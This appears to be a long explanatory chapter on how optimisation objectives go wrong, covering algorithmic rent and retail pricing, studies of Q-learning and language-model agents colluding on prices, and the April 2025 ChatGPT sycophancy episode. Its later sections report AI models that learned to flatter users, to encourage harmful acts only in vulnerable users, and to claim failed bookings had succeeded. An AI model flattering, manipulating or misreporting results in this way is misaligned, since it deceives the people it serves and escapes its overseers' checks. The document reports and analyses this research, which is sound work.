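Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, studied 9,396 Airbnb properties in seven American cities. Hosts who adopted Smart Pricing charged 5.7 per cent less per night on average and took in 8.6 per cent more revenue. These figures imply about 15 per cent more booked nights.

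Whether the hosts gained depends on costs that the training rule leaves out. A host who previously let 20 nights at £100 would now let about 23 at £94.30 and earn £172 more, or about £57 for each extra night, before Airbnb's fee. A host whose costs are £20 a night gains from the change, but one who spends £70 a night on cleaning and laundry loses money on it.

Hosts chose whether to adopt Smart Pricing, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Some may have improved their listings when they switched it on. Zhang and colleagues also found that the revenue gap between White and Black hosts shrank by 71 per cent among adopters, but Black hosts were 41 per cent less likely to adopt. A tool can therefore help the hosts who use it and still widen the gap among all hosts.

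### RealPage's prices for rival landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents each day for the flats in a building. Landlords do not have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025). The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave the company confidential data on their rents and leases, that the software used this data to advise their rivals, and that RealPage had about 80 per cent of the market for such software.

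The department's evidence about the objective came largely from RealPage's own statements. The company had described its products as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". One executive said there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing in a way that keeps the whole industry down. Another told a landlord that it could use rivals' data to spot a chance to raise a rent by $50 instead of $10.

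Plaintiffs choose the quotations that help them most. JURIST's *US DOJ sues landlords over rent price-fixing algorithms* (2025) includes a longer marketing passage, which promises to curb landlords' instinct to slash rents in a weak market, but also to stop them from holding rents steady while they rapidly lose tenants. Any competent adviser to a single landlord might make the second promise.

However, advising one landlord can lead to different rents than advising all of them. Suppose two landlords own similar buildings with negligible running costs, and each lets 120 − 0.1 × their own rent + 0.05 × the other's rent flats.

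| | Rent, A | Rent, B | Flats let, A | Flats let, B | Monthly income, A | Monthly income, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own income | £800 | £800 | 80 | 80 | £64,000 | £64,000 |
| Both maximise their joint income | £1,200 | £1,200 | 60 | 60 | £72,000 | £72,000 |
| A undercuts B | £900 | £1,200 | 90 | 45 | £81,000 | £54,000 |

At £1,200, each landlord earns £8,000 a month more than under competition, tenants pay 50% more, and 40 more flats stand empty. But either landlord could earn even more by undercutting the other, and this incentive normally keeps rents down. Anything that makes landlords less likely to undercut, or more confident that others won't, pushes rents towards £1,200.

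The Justice Department objected to the sharing of data and to RealPage features that limited rent cuts or aligned landlords' prices. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), to which RealPage agreed, describes these features in some detail. The department did not need to show that RealPage's formula added up competing landlords' incomes.

| Practice | How it could keep rents up | What the judgment requires |
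|---|---|---|
| Using rivals' confidential data in daily recommendations | Landlords learn what rivals really charge, not only what they advertise | RealPage must stop, with a narrow exception for buildings that lack their own data |
| Training models on rivals' leases | Models learn how tenants in the same local market respond | Data must be at least 12 months old and exclude active leases, and models may not identify geographic effects below state level |
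| Limiting how far a recommended rent can move in a day | Looser limits on rises than on cuts make rents quick to climb and slow to fall | The limits must be the same in both directions |
| Lowering the target number of leases | With fewer flats to fill, the software can recommend a higher rent | RealPage may only round the target to a whole number |
| Accepting recommendations automatically | Landlords stop making their own decisions | Each landlord must set its own limits first |
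| Rewarding landlords for accepting | Landlords who might have undercut their rivals go along | RealPage may not reward acceptance or obstruct refusals |

Unequal limits on daily changes can make rents fall more slowly than they rise. Suppose the software may raise a rent by up to 3 per cent a day but lower it by only 1 per cent. If demand slumps and the best rent falls from £1,000 to £900, the recommended rent takes 11 days to reach £900. When demand recovers, it returns to £1,000 in four days.

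None of these rules changes what the software maximises for a landlord. RealPage may still recommend the rents that bring in the most revenue for each building, and may still use data on rents that any prospective tenant could find out. The judgment restricts the data and the features around the formula, which is meant to make each landlord maximise revenue alone, as in the first row of the example.

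A judge approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid the department no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, but accepted a court-appointed monitor. WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina is pursuing its own case. The state's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

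Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. A court approved settlements in October (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover people who paid rent in buildings licensed to use the software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025 (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

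### What RealPage did to rents

Individual cases show little about how much the software raised rents. ProPublica, citing the government's complaint, reports that one landlord raised rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software. Without comparing similar buildings where the software wasn't used, nobody can tell how much of that increase the landlord would have made anyway.

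RealPage insists that its data historically pushed rents lower (The Real Deal, 2025). This claim has some support in weak markets. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that pricing algorithms make rents more responsive to market conditions, which can lower them in a downturn.

The same responsiveness makes coordination hard to detect. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) found that buildings with pricing software cut rents and filled more flats in the recession after 2008, then raised rents and accepted more empty flats in the recovery. A landlord acting alone might do the same, so they modelled the rents that would maximise each owner's separate profit and compared these with actual rents. They concluded that coordination had raised rents by an average of about $25 a month per flat.

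The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost higher, at about $70 a month for flats priced with such software and $3.8 billion for all renters in 2023. By that estimate, the class action's $360 million would return less than a tenth of that year's loss. Both figures depend on a model of how landlords would have behaved if they had competed fully. A small error in the rents it predicts can be as large as the estimated effect, since $25 is less than 2 per cent of a $1,500 rent.

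### Amazon's and Instacart's price tests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges in its 2023 antitrust complaint that Amazon used Project Nessie to predict which products other online shops would raise in price if Amazon did. The FTC says Amazon then raised its prices for those products and kept them high if the other shops followed. It also alleges that this earned Amazon more than $1 billion and that the company suspended Nessie during periods of closer public attention, such as its Prime Day sales. Amazon replied that the project was meant to stop its price-matching from producing unsustainably low prices, and that it had abandoned Nessie years earlier.

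Predicting whether rivals will match a price rise is valuable because the rise is risky only if they don't. Suppose an item costs Amazon $16 and sells 1,000 times a week at $20, for a weekly profit of $4,000. At $22, Amazon would sell 950 and earn $5,700 if a rival matched the rise, but sell 500 and earn $3,000 if the rival stayed at $20. Compared with staying at $20, Amazon would gain $1,700 or lose $1,000 a week, so the rise increases profit on average if the chance of a match is above 37 per cent. If the rival does match, its shoppers also pay $2 more, even if they have never dealt with Amazon.

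Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, offered software that let shops test different prices on different customers. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published an investigation in which 437 volunteers checked prices for the same baskets of groceries at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and some differed by as much as 23 per cent. Instacart replied that the tests were random and used no personal data, but ended them later that month.

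The volunteers' prices show that people paid different amounts for the same goods, but not that Instacart tailored prices to individuals or that the average price went up. In a price test, the unlucky group pays more, whereas in an ordinary A/B test of a website it gets a slightly worse page. What the shop learns from the group that pays more also helps it decide how much to charge everybody else.

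In Nessie and these tests, the measure seems to have closely matched the firm's aim. RealPage's products also did roughly what their marketing promised landlords. The dispute in all three cases is over who pays, whereas feed companies have often had to argue about whether their measure was meaningful.

### Software that learns not to compete

Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without any agreement or communication. In the example of the two landlords, the one who undercuts earns an extra £9,000 in the first month. If the rival responds by dropping to £800 for good, the undercutter then earns £8,000 a month less than before. A landlord who cares enough about later months will leave the rent at £1,200, and so will the rival.

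Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple software could learn to do this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each price in each situation. After every round, the program updates the entry for the price it has just tried:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value available next)

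Here α is the learning rate, and δ is the weight on the next round relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, staying at £1,200 is worth £72,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = £720,000 to a landlord. Undercutting once and then earning the competitive income is worth £81,000 + 0.9 × £640,000 = £657,000. A program that has learned these values keeps the rent at £1,200. With δ = 0.5, the two values are £144,000 and £145,000, so the program undercuts.

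Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the high price. These punishments suggest that the high prices came from collusion. Programs can also charge too much because they have failed to learn, but a firm would soon replace such software. Collusion weakened with more competitors but remained substantial with three or four.

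Nobody had instructed the programs to collude. Each maximised its own profit, as its owner would want, and buyers paid higher prices as a result.

The main objection is that learning was slow, taking hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would last 57 years. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices began to rise much earlier, and call the time scale an open issue. A firm could also train its software in a simulated market first, but the simulation would have to resemble the real market, including rivals' software.

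Prices also depend on which learning method the sellers use. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven common methods in a market where buyers always choose the cheapest seller. Of the 21 pairings that did not involve a method called UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices after 10 million rounds. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed 93 per cent of the way from cost to the maximum allowed. Results for Q-learning are therefore a poor guide to pricing software in general, and firms rarely disclose what they use.

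### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in a real market, German petrol stations, which gained wide access to pricing software in 2017. No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers treated a station as an adopter if it suddenly began to change prices more often and react faster to rivals.

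Margins did not rise at stations that adopted the software but had no local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted it. If both did, margins rose by 28 per cent, according to the study's 2020 draft, enough to turn a margin of 8 cents a litre into about 10. The rise took around a year to appear, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. If the software had merely helped stations understand their customers, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors.

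Some of the stations the study counts as adopters may simply change prices often without using the software. Stations also choose when to adopt, perhaps because they expect margins to change, so Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from how widely the rest of its brand had adopted, since head offices often made that decision. That works only if a head office did not change its pricing strategy in some other way at the same time. The data also cannot show what the programs had learned, because software that reacts instantly to every price cut would discourage cuts even if it never learned anything.

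### Language models as pricing agents

Large language models need no long training in a particular market, so the objection about speed does not apply to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two such models control of competing firms' prices. They instructed each model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. The models could communicate only through their prices, and they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. A later version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

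Small differences in the wording of the instructions had large effects. Agents whose instructions repeated the aim of long-run profit earned profits close to a monopolist's, while agents whose instructions mentioned selling more by lowering the price set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset some sessions to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of the cause of the high prices.

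*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether collusion between AI agents lasts when firms differ from one another. The researchers used an open model, DeepSeek-R1, and told some agents to maximise profit over a long period ("patient") and others over a short one.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
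| One patient, one short-term | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the agents weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. The result for unequal data supports the theory behind the RealPage case, since a seller who cannot see a rival's price cuts cannot punish them. The petrol findings are also consistent with these results, because stations that set prices in different ways may not be able to coordinate.

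Fish and colleagues report that high prices persisted when firms used different pricing agents. The apparent contradiction is partly a difference in emphasis, because an increase of 7 or 10 per cent is much smaller than one of 22 per cent, but buyers would still notice it.

Prices also depend on how a firm connects a model to its market. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose one price every round. Agents that received only summaries and set a range of prices for 25 rounds at a time moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An engineer might choose the second arrangement just to make fewer calls to an expensive model, and a regulator who read only the instructions would miss the difference.

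All these experiments use invented markets with a handful of sellers and stable demand. Real sellers also face new entrants, changing costs and buyers who search for bargains. The experiments show that the outcome is possible and which conditions favour it, but not how common it is. Keppo and colleagues say there is little public data on firms' use of language models for pricing because the practice is so recent.

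### Pricing laws in December 2026

Competition law in the United States typically deals with agreements. It covers landlords who knowingly pool data through a vendor, but Calvano and colleagues note that it is poorly suited to programs that learn to keep prices high without an agreement. Since January 2026, a stricter California law has barred firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. Several cities, including San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis, have moved to stop landlords from setting rents with software like RealPage's.

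Most of the newer laws concern "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes where these laws stood in mid-November. The details of the federal proposal come from *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026).

| Authority | Measure | Status in mid-November 2026 |
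|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland | Bans on surveillance pricing | Enacted |
| Seattle | Similar ban | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Ban, with exceptions for genuine discounts and loyalty schemes | Passed on 12 November, awaiting the mayor's signature; takes effect a year after becoming law |
| New York State | Similar ban | Passed in June 2026, unsigned by the governor |
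| FTC | Draft policy under which firms would have to disclose personalised prices in some circumstances | Proposed in August 2026 |

New York City could fine a firm up to $1,000 for each violation. A shop that overcharges a customer by $5 would still profit on average if the chance of a fine were below 0.5 per cent, so the ban's effectiveness depends on how often the city detects violations. Detection may be difficult because, according to Smalley, public evidence of surveillance pricing is limited. The city council cited a whistleblower's account of a ride-hailing app that charged people more when their phone batteries were low. In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

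These bans on surveillance pricing would do little about the cases with the most evidence. RealPage set prices by flat rather than by tenant. According to the FTC, Nessie predicted what rival shops would do. If Instacart's account is right, its tests used no personal data, so the bans would not have stopped them. The bans would also allow two sellers' separate programs to learn to avoid price cuts, as long as each seller charged all its customers the same high price.

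## User approval as a reward signal: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that the chatbot flattered them absurdly. Excessive flattery or agreement by a chatbot is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and on 2 May it published an unusually detailed account of how the reward signal had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company admitted there that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

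A second account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), appeared in the New York Times that November. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

### A new signal and a weaker restraint

In the last stage of training, GPT-4o writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, as in a feed's ranking score, but training builds the effect of that weight into the model, so OpenAI had to replace the whole model to undo the update.

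The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, a user who shares a poor business plan might give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and a candid one a thumbs-down, and training on those ratings would favor flattery.

| | Primary signal | User approval | Total, approval weight 0 | Total, approval weight 0.4 | Total, approval weight 0.8 |
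|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.22 |

The primary signal favours candour by the same margin throughout, but once the weight on approval passes 0.6, training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In the example, the candid answer leads by 0.3 at first. If one change cuts that lead by 0.2 and another by 0.15, either alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but together they put the flattering one ahead by 0.05.

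OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no weights and described no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the problem that signal caused.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI's automated tests of coding, maths, chat and personality generally looked good, as did an A/B test on a small number of users. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but no test required for launch measured it. The only warning came from staff who tried the model by hand, in what the company calls "vibe checks".

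Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that employees called this version "HH" and that it stood out among a handful of candidates in the A/B test. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Thumbs data and other changes weakened the primary signal | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
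| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
| Testers' objection | The model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy |
| Reason for launching | Positive signals from users | Performance metrics won |
| Measures of success | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" | Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure |
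| Replacement | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | "GG", a March version that was also sycophantic |

In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because its numbers were good, although some testers were uneasy. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. A vague feeling that something is off is hard to act on, but if staff discussed sycophancy by name, the company overrode a warning about behaviour its own rules discouraged. Both versions could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. The Times's evidence for the Slack channel is the word of three unnamed employees. Neither account identifies who made the final decision, although Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

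The post-mortem is most credible where it embarrasses OpenAI. The company had little to gain by admitting that it launched the model despite its testers' doubts, and outsiders would have struggled to discover this so soon. But it had reasons to say little about return rates, which would have made the episode look like a pursuit of engagement, or about any more explicit warnings, which could be quoted in court. Users had also already noticed this failure, and OpenAI might never have published a post-mortem about a less conspicuous one.

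OpenAI withdrew HH once it saw the effects, even though HH had won the company's test, which suggests an honest mistake of measurement. Its decision to return to GG is harder to classify. Chief executive Sam Altman had publicly described "the last couple of" updates, including GG, as too sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG then remained the default for months.

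Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show how serious the harm could be, but not how many crises the reward signal caused, because some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway and the April update was the default for only a few days.

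### Experiments with approval as a reward

Meta tested a similar signal on real users of its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether an answer would receive a "love" reaction, then used that prediction as a reward. They changed only the weight on this reward, keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

| Weight on love | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
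|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had not finished. Its tone also became more cheerful. The helpfulness score in the table comes from a model trained on expert judgements, not from users.

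This experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, since a fairly small weight on approval changed the chatbot's behaviour while the other weights stayed the same. It also shows that rare reactions can change how a model behaves. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of messages, so a 28 per cent increase meant about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10.

Approval and engagement can also conflict, because a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye gives people less reason to continue. Meta optimises its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger directly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception, version 12, reduced activity per active user by 2.9 per cent, even though its answers scored higher than the previous version's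 about 71 per cent of the time on a reward model trained on user conversations. The team concluded that it had optimised the reward model too hard, and now aims to keep that win rate below 65 per cent. This limit helps prevent a faulty proxy from reducing engagement, but it does not stop a chatbot from using flattery to keep users engaged.

Training on approval could also do more harm to some users than to others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some "gameable" users rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions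 and encourage them, while treating everyone else properly.

Such behaviour is easy to miss. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none from the 2 per cent. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also gave these models about the same scores as before training. In another setting, a chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter such conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped making this false claim but began to talk users out of booking.

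Williams and colleagues used simulated users, chose settings where they expected trouble, and wrote the rules for what gameable users would reward. Their experiments therefore show that a model can learn to single out a small group of users, but not how often real users give feedback that would teach it to do so.

### Whether people prefer flattering answers

People may generally rate flattery highly, which would make OpenAI's A/B result less surprising. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised their behaviour. Those who received support rated the answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use the chatbot again. They were also 10 per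 cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

But the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking blame rather than liking flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, and a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. After trying all three, 54.6 per cent of 500 people chose to continue with the flattering one, against the third expected by chance. They chose it because they felt understood, not because its advice was better. In a separate three-week study, people who used the flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51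 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A thumbs-up at the end of a chat would capture the feeling of being understood but not the lower satisfaction that came later.

More flattery does not always win more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two more flattering versions and one that put accuracy ahead of agreement. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. When a simulated user kept challenging the chatbots' answers, the accurate version was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 60 per cent and the most flattering one 9 per cent.

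Users may therefore penalise candour in their ratings more than they reward extra flattery, perhaps because ordinary chatbots are already quite agreeable. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in each of the two tasks, so they could have missed a modest preference for flattery. But HH won its A/B test, so some extra flattery evidently helped, or came with other improvements that people liked. The backlash after launch may mean that people tire of repeated flattery, or that the users who complained were not typical of those who clicked thumbs-up.

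### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle changes.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that researchers at Common Sense Media and Stanford found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These improvements are evidence that OpenAI changed its models, but they don't show whether a tester's objection would now stop a launch.

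OpenAI said in its post-mortem that it had not made personal advice a primary focus before the April update. Personal advice has remained an important use of ChatGPT. By November 2026, about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations sought life advice, according to an internal document described in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's researchers warned that ChatGPT's advice on relationships could inflame emotions.

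### Engagement goals since the update

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced intense competition. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The goal gave managers a reason to prefer a warmer personality if that brought people back, but it does not prove that the company wanted more flattery, because OpenAI could also have met it with faster answers or better search.

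OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Mark Zuckerberg defended time spent on Instagram in much the same way. Return visits probably reflect usefulness when someone is debugging code. Cheng and colleagues' results are evidence against relying on return visits to judge personal advice, since people were more inclined to return to the chatbot that left them less willing to make peace.

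OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also ran a month-long experiment with 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use it more, but a company that counts frequent use as success still cannot assume that its most frequent users benefit most.

ChatGPT missed OpenAI's internal goal of a billion users by the end of 2025 and reached that number in about July 2026, according to the Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026).

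In December 2026 OpenAI changed its main business metric. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that president Greg Brockman told staff to focus on "time-discounted revenue", meaning expected future revenue converted to its value today. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), Brockman called weekly users a proxy that is still one step away from revenue. The company still plans to keep increasing weekly users, according to a person familiar with the matter.

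How much ChatGPT flatters its users will depend partly on who pays for it. A business that uses it to check contracts presumably wants to hear about mistakes, while advertising usually earns more when people use a product more. OpenAI says both its business sales and its advertising are growing quickly.

Whether a change looks profitable also depends on the discount rate. Suppose a more flattering ChatGPT would bring in $10 million more this year but lose $12 million two years later as people stopped trusting it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the later loss is worth $12 million ÷ 1.05² = $10.9 million today, which is more than the gain. At 20 per cent, it is worth $12 million ÷ 1.2² = $8.3 million, and the change looks profitable. Brockman also told staff that most projects should use shorter time horizons, such as six months, which would leave out the later loss.

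## Ways of setting an objective, and the evidence for them

Suppose a grocery app tests a new ranking that moves products people tend to buy on impulse towards the top of the page. Before the test, the company decides that reorders over the next 28 days must not fall by more than 0.2 per cent. Orders in the same session rise by 2 per cent, but over the next 28 days customers who saw the new ranking reorder 0.4 per cent less than those who saw the old one.

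If 10,000 customers normally place 5,000 orders in the first session and 15,000 over the next 28 days, the new ranking gains 100 orders in the first session and loses 60 over the next 28 days, a net gain of 40. But if the missing orders come from customers who have started to shop elsewhere, the app may lose another 60 in the following 28 days, leaving it 20 orders down. Someone has to judge how likely that is before deciding whether to launch. Firms and researchers have tried or proposed several ways to choose that person and inform the decision.

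### A written goal and a named owner

The simplest practice is to write down the goal, the metrics that stand in for it and the name of the person who may change them. For the grocery app, the goal might be that customers find their weekly shop easy and want to come back, and the objective owner might be the head of product. If the written goal were only "more orders", the ranking team could reasonably call the 2 per cent rise a success.

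*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) sets out a template for a fuller document. Its six sections cover basic details, the system's purpose, its effects on outside groups, engineering, testing and maintenance. The designers state what the system maximises and how they scaled the terms against each other. They also list "oversight metrics", which somebody must watch but the system does not maximise, and explain why these are not part of the objective. For the grocery app, 28-day reorders would be an oversight metric. The maintenance section gives the dates and events that trigger a review, such as a metric crossing a limit, and logs every change and the reason for it.

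The log matters because people adapt to a system once it is live, so a description written at launch goes out of date. Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. They worked with its designers to draw up questions, such as which outputs would make Meta take it offline and who could veto its operation. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) recommends such reports to regulators as well as designers. Neither paper offers evidence that a report has prevented a failure.

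Someone also has to act on what a document contains. Facebook's team explained its 2018 weights in an internal note. If the note had required a review when users' ratings of their feeds fell, that review would have come within months, but Zuckerberg would still have decided how to respond.

Naming an owner can also give one person control over the information about a system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a city's public register of algorithms, where the product owner who commissions one of the systems also supplies the information that other staff publish about it. An owner in that position has little reason to disclose problems with the system.

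### Checking the target against a better measure

Before training a model, a team can compare its target variable with a better but more expensive measure on a small sample. This practice has better evidence than any other in this section, because researchers in the hospital study used medical records to find the bias in predicted cost, and a new target removed most of it on past data.

The grocery app's model predicts whether a shopper will add a product to the basket. A week after delivery, an analyst could ask buyers whether they were glad they had bought the product. With 400 answers about products that people searched for and 400 about products the ranking suggested, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, so the analyst could tell an approval rate of 80 per cent from one of 60. The data scientists might then train the model to predict which products people buy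 again.

This check takes little effort and comes early, but it requires a better measure, which CarCorp, for example, never got from its car dealers. The check also does not help when the objective measures exactly what the firm wants.

### Limits fixed before the test

InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes a system that stops one team from launching a change that harms another team's metrics. For example, according to the company's engineers, whom Mixpanel's *Guardrail metrics* quotes, leaving house rules off the checkout page might raise bookings but lower ratings. Airbnb has three rules for sending a change to review or keeping a test running:

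- **Impact:** a metric has fallen by more than a preset limit.
- **Power:** the result is still too uncertain. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, might have to be below 0.8 times the limit.
- **Significance:** a sensitive metric such as revenue has fallen by a statistically significant amount, however small.

With a limit of 0.2 per cent, the grocery app would need a standard error below 0.16 percentage points. If the standard deviation of reorders per customer is about equal to the mean, the test needs roughly 780,000 customers in each group. An app with 100,000 per group would have a standard error of 0.45 percentage points. It could enforce a limit no lower than about 0.56 per cent, so a fall of 0.4 per cent would get through. Airbnb can likewise set looser limits for tests that cover fewer users.

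Even the large test makes mistakes. With a standard error of 0.16 points, the impact rule would work as follows.

| True change in reorders | Chance that the rule stops the launch |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| −0.2% | 50% |
| −0.4% | 89% |

If the app applied the same rule to ten unrelated metrics, it would stop 67 per cent of harmless changes. Somebody therefore needs the power to waive a limit. Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers eventually stopped about five of them. The figures do not show whether the rest were false alarms or whether the reviewers accepted real harm to one metric for the sake of another.

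Rydberg (2026) argues in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* that a company should set its limits before it sees the results, because otherwise people will explain away every fall in a metric. Every experiment at Spotify must monitor certain guardrail metrics, such as app stability. In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen alone. Spotify sets the required guardrails for the whole screen so that no team can skip them by accident.

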